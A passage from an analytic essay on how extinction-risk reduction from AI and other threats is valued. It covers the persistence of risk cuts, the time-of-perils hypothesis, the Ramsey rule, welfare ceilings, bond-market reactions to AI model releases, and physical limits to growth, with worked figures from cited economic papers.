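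A second example shows how much money can depend on this. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. They assumed that if humanity survived, there would be ten billion people for a million years. At their highest estimate of the risk, 2% per century, each extra year of human life would cost about 12 cents.

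Thorstad also counts the other ways humanity might die out. If the total extinction risk is 20% per century, the same cut costs $50 per year of life even if it lasts forever, and $250 if it lasts only a century. This fivefold difference matches the permanent-cut formula, since at a 20% risk the permanent cut protects about five centuries on average instead of one.

Thorstad's correction doesn't show that biosecurity is a poor investment, since the costs fall sharply if total risk is lower. But anyone who multiplies a small Δp by a million-year V needs a reason to think the other dangers are small.

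### Persistence

Few measures last for exactly one century or forever, so Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, treats the duration of a cut in risk as a separate variable, called persistence. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it. A shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years.

In the report's worked example, the extinction hazard is 0.22% a year for the next century, which adds up to a 20% risk, and 0.01% a year after that. The universe lasts 10,000 years, every year has the same value, and there is no discounting apart from extinction risk. An action that halves the hazard for five years is worth 28.6 years of value.

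Most of this follows from the one-off formula. Halving the hazard for five years makes survival about 0.56% more likely, and the future is worth about 5,100 years. If the hazard stayed at 0.22% forever, the future would be worth only about 450 years, and the same action would be worth 2.5 years, half of the five years it lasts. The eventual fall in risk therefore makes the action more than eleven times as valuable, even though the action does nothing to cause that fall.

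Making a cut in risk last longer brings diminishing returns when the underlying risk is constant. Extending protection from one year to two adds more than extending it from 100 years to 101, because humanity is less likely to be around for the later year. Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures have large effects for longer than fifty years. Politics and technology change, and someone else may well take a similar measure later.

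That last possibility matters even for measures that work perfectly. Suppose a government adopts a ten-year safety rule that another government would have adopted four years later. The earlier decision adds only the first four years of protection. If it also leads the second government to abandon its own rule, even that gain may disappear, because protection then ends four years earlier than it would have. Early action is worth most when the danger is concentrated in the period before others would have acted.

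The effects of safety research may last longer than those of regulation, because people can keep using what they learn. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how AI developers use their computing power, each unit of progress in safety knowledge halves all later hazards. In the model's reference scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Halving all hazards from the start lowers it to 50%, and halving them again lowers it to 29%. These gains are very large, but each is smaller than the last, and their total cannot exceed the original 75 percentage points.

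*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar stock of knowledge and examines how much the results depend on that knowledge staying useful. If methods that control today's systems fail on stronger ones, the research has lowered the hazard only temporarily.

### The time of perils

In Thorstad's argument, q cancels only if the danger removed this century is typical of the dangers in every later century. Many people who worry about AI reject this assumption. They think extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few decades or centuries. This is the time of perils hypothesis, a name that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

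Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, each with risk q, and that the risk afterwards is q′ per century. A civilisation that has reached safety can expect a future worth V_safe = v(1 − q′)/q′. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a fraction f as

fv(1 − (1 − q)^N) + fq(1 − q)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first term is at most one century, but the second can be large. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, fq, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

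Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, and that this century's risk is cut by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. V_safe is then 999 centuries. The first term gives 0.04 centuries and the second gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or 15.98, so the cut is worth about 16 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century. The table gives other cases, all with a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period.

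| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on safety. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

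For a danger that passes within the present century, the formula reduces to Δp × V, where Δp is the cut in risk and V is the value of surviving. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, surviving is worth 1,000 centuries, so the cut is worth 20 centuries. A one-time AI transition would fit this case best.

The effect of the time-of-perils hypothesis also depends on time preference, and is large mainly for people who give distant welfare nearly full weight. With no discounting except for extinction risk, the two-point cut is worth 2,000 years. With ρ = 1% and γ = 0.5%, V cannot exceed 200 years even in a perfectly safe future, so the same cut is worth at most four years.

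### Is AI a danger that passes?

Thorstad doubts that a sharp fall in risk is coming. Pessimists think extinction risk is high because new technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning, the risk should rise. Someone who expects a sharp fall must explain how humanity will learn to control its inventions well enough to cut the risk from perhaps 20% per century to 0.1% or less.

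Growing wisdom might lower the risk. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and the philosopher Toby Ord hopes for progress in virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds it unclear how wisdom would reduce risk. A government that represents 5% of the world's people might take extinction more seriously if it represented everyone, but its constituency would grow only twentyfold, less than the pessimist needs.

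Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural extinction risk this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential catastrophe as a whole. Settlements on Mars would not obviously stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken control of the Earth.

Critics reply that lasting danger would be strange, though Thorstad treats it as the natural assumption. Humanity has existed for about 300,000 years, which would be practically impossible at a 20% risk per century. If the risk is that high now, something has raised it recently, and a later fall would be no more surprising than a permanently high level. Even for individuals, dangers that kill one in five in period after period are rare, and most dangers either kill fairly soon or recede.

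This weakens the presumption against a time of perils but doesn't show that we are in one. Risk could fall somewhat and rise again with each new technology, and a drop in risk from 20% to 1% would not produce very large values. Muñoz Morán finds that, with the report's default numbers, adding a second dangerous period after a quieter interval reduces the value of cutting risk by only about a quarter. A long series of such periods would reduce it much more.

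Some critics also expect a larger civilisation to be harder to destroy. If humanity lived in many places and each might survive independently, the chance of losing all of them would fall quickly as the number of places grew. AI is a difficult case for this argument, because a misaligned system that could travel or communicate between settlements could threaten them all, so their risks would not be independent.

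The argument that matters most for AI is Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other extinction risk. The arrival of superintelligence would then be both the greatest danger and the way to safety, and averting an AI catastrophe would gain far more than a chance to face the next threat. Thorstad explicitly sets this argument aside, saying only that it depends on questions too difficult to settle in the same paper. His doubts about wisdom and space settlement therefore leave this possibility open, though nobody has shown that a safely built superintelligence would keep extinction risk low for thousands of centuries.

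Economists who model AI risk distinguish two kinds. Gan uses "state hazard" for the danger of having a system of a given strength in the world, and "step hazard" for the danger of advancing to a stronger one. State hazard accumulates for as long as the system exists, while step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. If most of the danger is step hazard, it ends when capabilities stop advancing, and reducing it is close to a one-off cut. If most of it is state hazard, it lasts until somebody finds a way to make the systems safe.

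Current scenarios include a lot of both kinds of risk. Half of the hazard in the reference scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is state risk. Gan models only the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts eighteen months. The model shows how a very large risk could fit into a short period, but not whether the risk would be over by the end.

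### Can a richer society buy its way to safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, agree with Thorstad that earlier writers had mostly asserted the time of perils "without strong defense". They offer an economic reason to expect one. As people become richer, they benefit less from extra consumption, while their lives and future become more valuable, so they should be willing to give up a growing share of their income for safety. Extinction risk may then rise while a society is developing dangerous technology and fall once it is rich enough to care more about survival. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have proposed a similar one for pollution.

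In the model, A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of potential output that society consumes, so consumption is Ax. Society gives up the rest by banning dangerous methods of production or paying for protection, such as systems that detect pandemics. The yearly hazard is

hazard = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. If x stays the same, better technology always makes the world more dangerous.

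Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. Doubling A then doubles the hazard if society consumes the same fraction x as before. If society instead keeps its consumption at the old level, x falls by half, which divides the doubled hazard by four and leaves it at half its original level. A society that devoted all of its growth to safety would therefore become steadily safer while its consumption stayed constant.

A society that plans well divides its growth between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the benefit of extra consumption declines fast enough as consumption rises, the best policy makes the hazard fall so quickly that its total over all future time is finite. Humanity then has a positive chance of never destroying itself. The result holds at any discount rate, so it does not depend on the planner caring especially about the distant future.

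If they are right, V could be enormous. Natural dangers would remain, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk from these is less than one in 870,000 a year. If this were the only risk left, and value neither grew nor was discounted over time, V would exceed 870,000 years of value. A one-off cut of one percentage point in the risk of an AI catastrophe would then be worth more than 8,700 years of value.

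Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when most pessimists blame technology. Even technology meant for safety can be dangerous. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The 2024 model addresses part of this criticism by letting technology raise the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the model withstands the criticism.

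The assumption of good policy is harder to defend, because wealth may make a society willing to buy safety without giving anyone the authority to buy it. Every country benefits when another pays to reduce extinction risk, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Voters and politicians may also care little about people who will live in a thousand years. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that danger itself makes societies more short-sighted, and they recommend binding international agreements for that reason.

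Faster growth is also less clearly helpful when the danger comes from developing technology. A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may be high, because stagnation prolongs exposure to existing dangers. But according to passages from the newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business blog, running a dangerous experiment sooner does not change its risk, and running experiments faster can raise total risk if the hazard increases more than proportionally with speed.

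AI may also remove the people who would make the choice. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner apply the Kuznets curve only to an economy in which humans are still in charge, and treat a takeover by misaligned AI as a separate kind of failure. A society would have to decide to spend more on safety before it lost control, and an eighteen-month transition would leave it little time to grow rich first. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people can still act early, because the prospect of faster growth makes the future more valuable and so justifies stricter safety policy today. But governments would have to see the transition coming and be able to restrain it.

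## How growth in consumption becomes growth in value

The Gordon formula treats the discount rate, r, and the growth rate, g, as independent. This is reasonable for a single company, whose dividends are too small a part of the economy to affect how investors discount the future. But the human future includes the whole economy. If everyone expects to be much richer later, an extra pound will matter less to them then, so they discount future money more heavily. A higher g therefore also raises r.

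### The Ramsey rule

An extra £100 does more for someone who lives on £10,000 a year than for someone who lives on £100,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and the number η measures its strength. When a person's consumption rises by 1%, the welfare they get from an extra pound falls by about η%. If their consumption doubles, an extra pound does 71% as much good as before at η = 0.5, half as much at η = 1, and a quarter as much at η = 2.

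To see how this links the two rates, suppose someone saves a pound this year and spends it next year with interest. They will then have 1 + r pounds. Their consumption will have grown by g, so each pound will bring only (1 + g)^(−η) times as much welfare as it would today. Next year's welfare also counts for less, by a factor of 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ now includes the extinction hazard as well as pure time preference. People save until one more pound saved gains exactly as much as it costs:

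(1 + r)(1 + g)^(−η)/(1 + ρ) = 1

At low rates this is very nearly

r = ρ + ηg

which is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Subtracting g from both sides gives the gap in the Gordon formula:

r − g = ρ + (η − 1)g

Growth has two opposite effects on the gap. It makes future payments larger, which narrows the gap by g, and it makes each future pound less useful, which widens it by ηg. The table shows the result at ρ = 1%.

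| η | r at 2% growth | Gap at 2% growth | r at 10% growth | Gap at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0 | 6% | −4% |
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 21% | 11% |

Faster growth from AI narrows the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate only if η is below 1. At η = 1 it has no effect on the gap, and at η = 2 it widens it. The bottom row starts from a 5% discount rate and 2% growth, where the stream is worth 33. If growth rises to 4.9%, the discount rate rises to 10.8%, and the value of the stream falls to 17. The value would have risen to 1,000 if the discount rate had stayed at 5%.

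When η is below 1, the sum diverges once g reaches ρ/(1 − η). With ρ = 1%, this threshold is 2% a year at η = 0.5 and 10% a year at η = 0.9. Measuring welfare instead of money gives the same threshold. If consumption grows at g, welfare eventually grows at γ = (1 − η)g, so ρ − γ is again ρ + (η − 1)g.

### How large is η?

Economists disagree about η and use values both above and below 1. Its inverse measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that economists usually set this inverse between 0.2 and 2, which puts η between 0.5 and 5.

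Interest rates provide some evidence about η, because the Ramsey rule predicts that they rise with expected growth. Chow and his co-authors tested this with inflation-linked bonds and with forecasts for 89 countries, and found that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are higher when expected growth is higher. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship. A positive relationship shows that η is above zero, but to use the Gordon formula we need to know whether η is above 1.

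The level of interest rates cannot settle this either. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%. If people expect growth of 2%, the Ramsey rule gives an η of about 0.9 when ρ is 1%, and about 1.3 when ρ is 0.1%. But the same calculation would have given a negative η during the pandemic, when real rates were well below zero, so something other than growth and impatience must also affect real rates.

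Simple models use η to describe both how people feel about uneven consumption over time and how they feel about risk, but the two attitudes may differ. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the equivalent of η = 1 for timing and 3 for risk. Only the timing value determines how growth affects r in the Ramsey rule.

The rule also assumes that growth makes extra consumption less useful, which might not hold. Chow and his co-authors cite work by Philip Trammell showing that a steady supply of new goods could keep extra consumption valuable however rich people become. The discount rate would then stay near ρ while growth rose, closing the gap between the two rates. The gap would also close if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's. But then general growth would leave nobody better off, so a stream of money could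 have an infinite present value while welfare stayed the same every year.

### A ceiling on yearly welfare

If η is above 1, there may be a limit to how good a year of life can be, however much a person consumes. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this idea to ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. In it, a person who consumes c in a year has welfare of

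u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

where ū is a constant and being dead counts as zero. (At η = 1 the second term becomes the logarithm of c.) When η is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so welfare approaches ū but never exceeds it. Without the constant, every life would count as worse than death.

Jones sets ū using the value people place on their own lives. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, six times the roughly $40,000 that an average person consumes. If we count present consumption as 1, ū must be 7 at η = 2. The average American's yearly welfare is then 7 − 1 = 6. Someone who consumes ten times as much has 6.9, and even infinite consumption would give 7, about a sixth more than today.

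The next table shows V, the value of the surviving future, in years of present welfare, calculated with Jones's welfare function. As in Jones's main example, the total discount rate on welfare is 2% a year after allowing for population growth. Infinite growth means that consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| η | No growth | 2% growth | 10% growth | Infinite growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 | infinite | infinite |
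| 1 | 50 | 58 | 92 | infinite |
| 2 | 50 | 54 | 57 | 58 |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | 54 | 54 |

At η = 2, lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.54 years of present welfare if the economy grows at 2%, and only about 8% more, 0.58 years, if growth is infinite. But at η = 0.5, growth of 10% makes the same reduction infinitely valuable.

Unlike the Gordon formula for money, these figures measure the loss of life itself. With a 2% discount rate on welfare, 2% growth and η = 2, the discount rate on money exceeds growth by 4 percentage points, so future consumption is worth 25 years of present consumption. The 54 years of welfare are worth 325 years of consumption, because each year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. At 10% growth, the value of future consumption falls to about 8 years of present consumption, while the value of future welfare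 rises to 342. A market price for all future consumption would therefore be a poor guide to the value of survival, and could even move in the opposite direction.

### How much risk would growth justify?

In the first of Jones's two models, society can run an AI that each year raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Since a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, the risk is at first as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people grow richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the risk becomes as bad as losing 10% of consumption.

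At η = 1 that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out. At η = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the initial cost is 12% of consumption, so society should not run the AI at either value of η.

Jones's second model puts all the extinction risk at the start. If humanity survives, AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or causes a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. Jones takes the extreme case, where consumption becomes infinite immediately. At η = 2, a singularity raises V from 54 to 58, so the greatest acceptable risk is 7.1%. At η = 3, it is 2.6%. When η is 1 or less, V after a singularity is infinite, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

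Jones finds that last implication unappealing and takes it as support for an η above 1. Someone who accepts the consequences of a low η need not be persuaded. A reader in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that imposing a ceiling simply assumes we should care little about enormously wonderful or terrible futures. The objection is partly right, because the ceiling is what makes the benefit from a singularity small. But a planner with a ceiling can still care enormously about how long the future lasts.

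Once yearly welfare is near its ceiling, V is roughly that ceiling divided by the discount rate on welfare. With η = 2 and 2% growth, lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.1% raises V from 54 years to about 1,160. A singularity would add less than 1% to this higher value, so the greatest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 0.7%. Jones notes that this risk falls to zero as the discount rate does. If the population is constant, a ceiling therefore keeps V finite at any positive discount rate, but V still grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

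### More people, or more minds

Even if the welfare of each life is limited, total welfare can keep growing if the population does. If total welfare is what counts and the population grows at rate n, total welfare eventually grows at n too. The sum then diverges once n reaches the discount rate, as in *The Paradox of Doom*. Jones's formulas allow for this by subtracting population growth from ρ.

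In one of Jones's examples, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% while the birth rate stays the same, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. Jones chooses a discount rate that leaves a gap of 0.55% without the lower death rate and 0.05% with it, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. At η = 2, a planner would accept a 91% risk of extinction for a singularity that also brought these longer lives, but only 3.1% for one that did not.

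The high figure does not depend entirely on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born every year, doubling everyone's lifespan eventually doubles the population. Jones calculates that a planner who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange for doubled lifespans. So a larger population makes extinction a greater loss, but a dangerous technology can also become more attractive if it allows the population to grow.

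Digital minds make the argument much stronger. Human populations grow slowly, but people could copy a conscious program as fast as they could build computers to run it. If the welfare of these programs counted as much as ours and their number grew by 10% a year, total welfare would soon grow by nearly 10% a year. With ρ at 1%, the sum would diverge no matter how low the ceiling on each mind's welfare was.

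A society that could choose the size of its population might avoid the ceiling. In Jones's function with η = 2, a given amount of total consumption produces the most total welfare when each person consumes two-sevenths of the present American average. As the economy grew, a planner maximizing total welfare would therefore create more people instead of making existing people richer. Total welfare would then grow at the same rate as total consumption, as if marginal utility did not diminish. The exact fraction is unreliable, because Jones chose the function to fit rich Americans and nobody knows whether it describes much poorer lives.

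This reply works only if extra lives add value. Someone who cares about average welfare can reject it, because the average stays below the ceiling no matter how many people live. The reply also requires the population to keep growing forever, which physical limits may prevent.

### What bond prices suggest

Financial markets offer some evidence about whether people expect AI to raise growth or extinction risk. Chow and his co-authors argue that either expectation should raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die. With ρ = 1% and η = 1, growth of 1% per person gives an interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, their benchmark for a transformative technology, the rate would be 31%.

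In March 2026, Halperin described the US real interest rate of 2.75% as the highest in at least twenty years, but within historical norms. Halperin concluded that markets are not confidently expecting 30% growth in the next decade or two. A rise in growth to 5% would be much harder to detect in interest rates, because monetary policy and inflation have also moved them.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for smaller changes in expectations by studying American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise on news of faster AI progress.

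The direction of the news seems to matter. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a fall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 4% of the time in a window of 30 days either side. A stricter test that allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another gives 3% and 12%, so the result is less certain over the longer window.

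Taken literally, the Ramsey rule would mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points after the average release, assuming η = 2. Alternatively, they may have lowered their combined yearly probability of extinction or an economy without scarcity by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that second change would add up to nearly three percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly probability at least that high, which seems implausible. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions restrictive and consider other explanations.

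One explanation is that AI benefits mainly rich households, which save much of what they gain and so push interest rates down. Another is that faster growth would make American government debt safer. But the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against the second explanation.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, found a similar pattern in the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that remains once temporary disturbances have passed. Most estimates of this rate in America have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but their four estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total over the three-day periods around AI news. This suggests that optimism about AI does not explain the overall rise, though it does not independently confirm the earlier finding,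 because they used the same kind of model releases.

### Safe and risky discount rates

Uncertainty can also keep interest rates from rising with expected growth. People save more if they fear that AI will make them poorer, even when they expect the economy as a whole to boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. In his earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expectations of such a technology raise interest rates substantially, so economic theory does not settle even whether the effect is to raise or lower them.

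A stream as uncertain as the future of the economy needs a discount rate that includes its risk. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This puts the discount rate well above the growth rate of 11%, so the Gordon formula gives a finite value. The value seems infinite when the stream is discounted at the safe interest rate, which is near zero and leaves out the risk.

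Wachter and Wachter find a milder version of the same effect. They infer long-run expected growth of about 7% a year from the large sums that technology companies are investing in AI. The safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return on shares rises by about three points. In their model, AI has a 4% chance each year after 2030 of becoming 2.7 times as productive, which amounts to expected growth of about 7% a year. AI companies have a finite value only if investors discount their earnings at a higher rate than that, which is a version of the Gordon condition.

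Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because AI affects both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If η is above 1, faster growth can raise the discount rate so much that shares lose value. Extinction risk lowers share prices more directly, since no one would be left to receive the dividends.

Chen (2026) calculates the size of this second effect with a model in *Hedging the Singularity*. The model assumes a 1% chance each year of a singularity, defined as a sudden jump in output that leaves ordinary households with a much smaller share. AI stocks cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend without extinction risk, and 20.5 times if one singularity in five causes extinction. Other stocks fall from 13.3 to 12.0 times their dividend. These ratios come from assumed numbers, not market prices. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and in the preface Chen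 acknowledges some mathematical errors, including a false proposition about when households would block AI development.

Chen's model can also produce an infinite share price. In one case, a singularity increases total output tenfold but halves what ordinary households consume. At the model's level of risk aversion, an extra pound is then worth sixteen times as much to them as before. AI shares pay out most when households most need money, so demand for them as insurance exceeds supply at any finite price. The infinite price comes from households' fear of poverty, so it does not mean that the future is infinitely valuable.

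## Whether growth in value can continue forever

If extinction risk stays constant, V is infinite only if value grows fast enough in every future century to offset discounting and risk. Analysts who value companies face a smaller version of this problem, because a successful young company can grow faster than the discount rate for years. The Gordon formula gives a meaningless answer for such a company, so analysts assume its growth will fade.

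### How valuers handle fast growth

Analysts forecast a company's payments year by year for a limited period and apply the Gordon formula only to later payments. Suppose a company will pay 1 next year, its payments grow at 10% a year until year ten and at 3% from then on, and the discount rate is 8%. The first ten payments are worth 10.1 today and the rest are worth 22.5, for a total of 32.6. If the fast growth lasts fifty years instead, the total is 122, and if it lasts a century, 381. A long enough period of fast growth can make the company worth any finite amount.

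Damodaran caps a company's permanent growth rate at the growth rate of the whole economy, because a company that outgrew the economy forever would eventually be larger than the economy. *Terminal Value*, a companion page to *The Little Book of Valuation*, uses the riskless interest rate as a rule of thumb for this cap, on the theory that the two rates converge in the long run.

By Damodaran's figures, the American economy grew by an average of 6.67% a year from 1954 to 2015, before adjusting for inflation, while ten-year government bonds yielded 5.93%. If that pattern lasted forever, a stream that grew with the economy would have infinite value if discounted at the bond rate, but not at the higher rate that investors apply to shares.

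Growth also costs money. As in Gordon and Shapiro's model, a company that earns a return R on new investments must retain a fraction g/R of its earnings to grow at rate g. With earnings of E next year, its value is

value = E(1 − g/R)/(r − g)

When R equals r, this simplifies to E/r, so the growth rate makes no difference. With earnings of 10 and a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth 125 however fast it grows, provided that g stays below r. If it earns 12% on new investments, it is worth 139 at 2% growth and 250 at 6%, and its value again rises without limit as g approaches 8%. Unbounded value therefore requires new investments that return more than the discount rate forever, and *Terminal Value* reports that some valuation experts think no company can sustain such returns.

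### What limits the whole economy

The world economy is not part of a larger economy that could cap its growth, but steady growth still leads to absurd figures. *High risk, low reward* starts from today's world output of about $12,000 per person and assumes it grows at 2.1% a year, an estimate for this century. Output per person then passes $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries, a period not much longer than the history of farming. Thorstad adds that a few centuries of exponential growth are an exception in millions of years of slower growth, and that no economist expects exponential growth to continue indefinitely.

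Even consuming $10¹⁰⁰ a year might not make life enormously better. In Jones's model, with η = 1 and a year of life now worth six years of consumption, raising annual consumption from $12,000 to $10¹⁰⁰ would make each year of life about 38 times as good. With steady consumption growth, welfare would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, so with a stable population any constant extinction hazard would keep V finite.

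A growing population could make total welfare grow exponentially, but people need matter and energy. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing at 2% a year would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky also cites an estimate that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

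Faster growth reaches these limits sooner, so an AI-driven boom would bring forward the end of exponential growth. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years. Karnofsky expects growth to slow down, accelerate until it reaches a limit, or end in a collapse, and thinks it is unlikely to continue at today's pace for thousands more years.

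### Could value per atom keep rising?

The argument from atoms assumes that people cannot keep getting more value out of the same matter. A modern physics textbook takes no more paper than an ancient book, and a better film needs no more electricity than a worse one. If quality could improve forever, a fixed stock of matter would not limit economic growth.

Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, replies with a deliberately extravagant example. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy could be a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,150 years. (Karnofsky uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 116 years.) For growth to continue at that rate for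 another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become twenty billion times better.

Karnofsky concedes that this does not prove endless growth impossible. Value could depend on how atoms are arranged, and the possible arrangements vastly outnumber the atoms. A thousand on-off switches, for example, have about 10³⁰¹ combinations. The ceiling on value might therefore be far higher than the example suggests. But a finite region with finite energy has only finitely many distinguishable arrangements. If each has a finite value, yearly value in that region cannot exceed the highest of those values.

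### Expansion at a limited speed

People could exceed the ceiling for one region by settling more regions. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), the most they could ever reach is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Anything beyond that is permanently out of reach because the expansion of space carries it away too quickly for even light to catch up.

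Exponential growth would exhaust this region long before anyone could settle it. Ord estimates that humanity uses 12 trillion watts of power and that all the reachable stars emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light. At 2% annual growth, power use would match that output in roughly 3,900 years, while light would need 30 billion years to reach even half of the galaxies.

The limit on speed also limits how quickly value can grow. If settlers travel in all directions at a constant speed, the radius of the settled region grows in proportion to time t, and its volume in proportion to t³. If value per unit of volume has a ceiling, yearly value can therefore grow no faster than t³ in the long run. At that pace, the yearly growth rate is about 3/t, which is 3% in year 100 of the expansion, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.0003% in year one million.

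Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses this pattern to estimate the value of preventing catastrophes. In the model, each star that settlers have reached adds the same value per year. Value grows along one cubic path until settlers have filled the Milky Way, then along a slower one because stars are sparser outside it. Tarsney leaves out the expansion of space, which matters only after billions of years and would slow growth further. On Ord's figures, even the nearest other group of galaxies will be unreachable in about 150 billion years, so expansion to new groups must end by then.

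Even cubic growth may be too optimistic. Thorstad points out that demographers expect the population to shrink, and that settlers would have to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries. A late start would also reduce the benefit, since humanity might die out before the expansion began.

### Why a constant risk outweighs cubic growth

If percentage growth slows toward zero, it eventually falls below any constant extinction risk. The table shows this for a risk of 10% per century, with no other discounting, if the Nth century from now is N³ times as valuable as the present one. The last column is the expected value of the following century divided by that of the century in the row.

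| Century | Value if humanity survives | Chance of surviving it | Expected value | Ratio of next to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 35% | 349 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 27,000 | 4.2% | 1,145 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 in 38,000 | 27 | 0.93 |
| 300 | 27 million | 1 in 53 trillion | 0.0000005 | 0.91 |

The expected value of each century rises for nearly thirty centuries and then falls towards zero. The total is equal to the value of 48,690 centuries like the present one. The ratio in the last column approaches 0.9, so the distant terms shrink almost exactly as in an ordinary geometric series.

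Mathematicians call this way of checking a sum the ratio test. If the ratio of each term to the one before approaches a limit L, the sum is finite when L is below 1 and diverges when L is above 1. (At exactly 1 the test gives no answer.) For the human future without time preference, the ratio is

(1 − extinction risk in the next period) × (value of the next period / value of this one)

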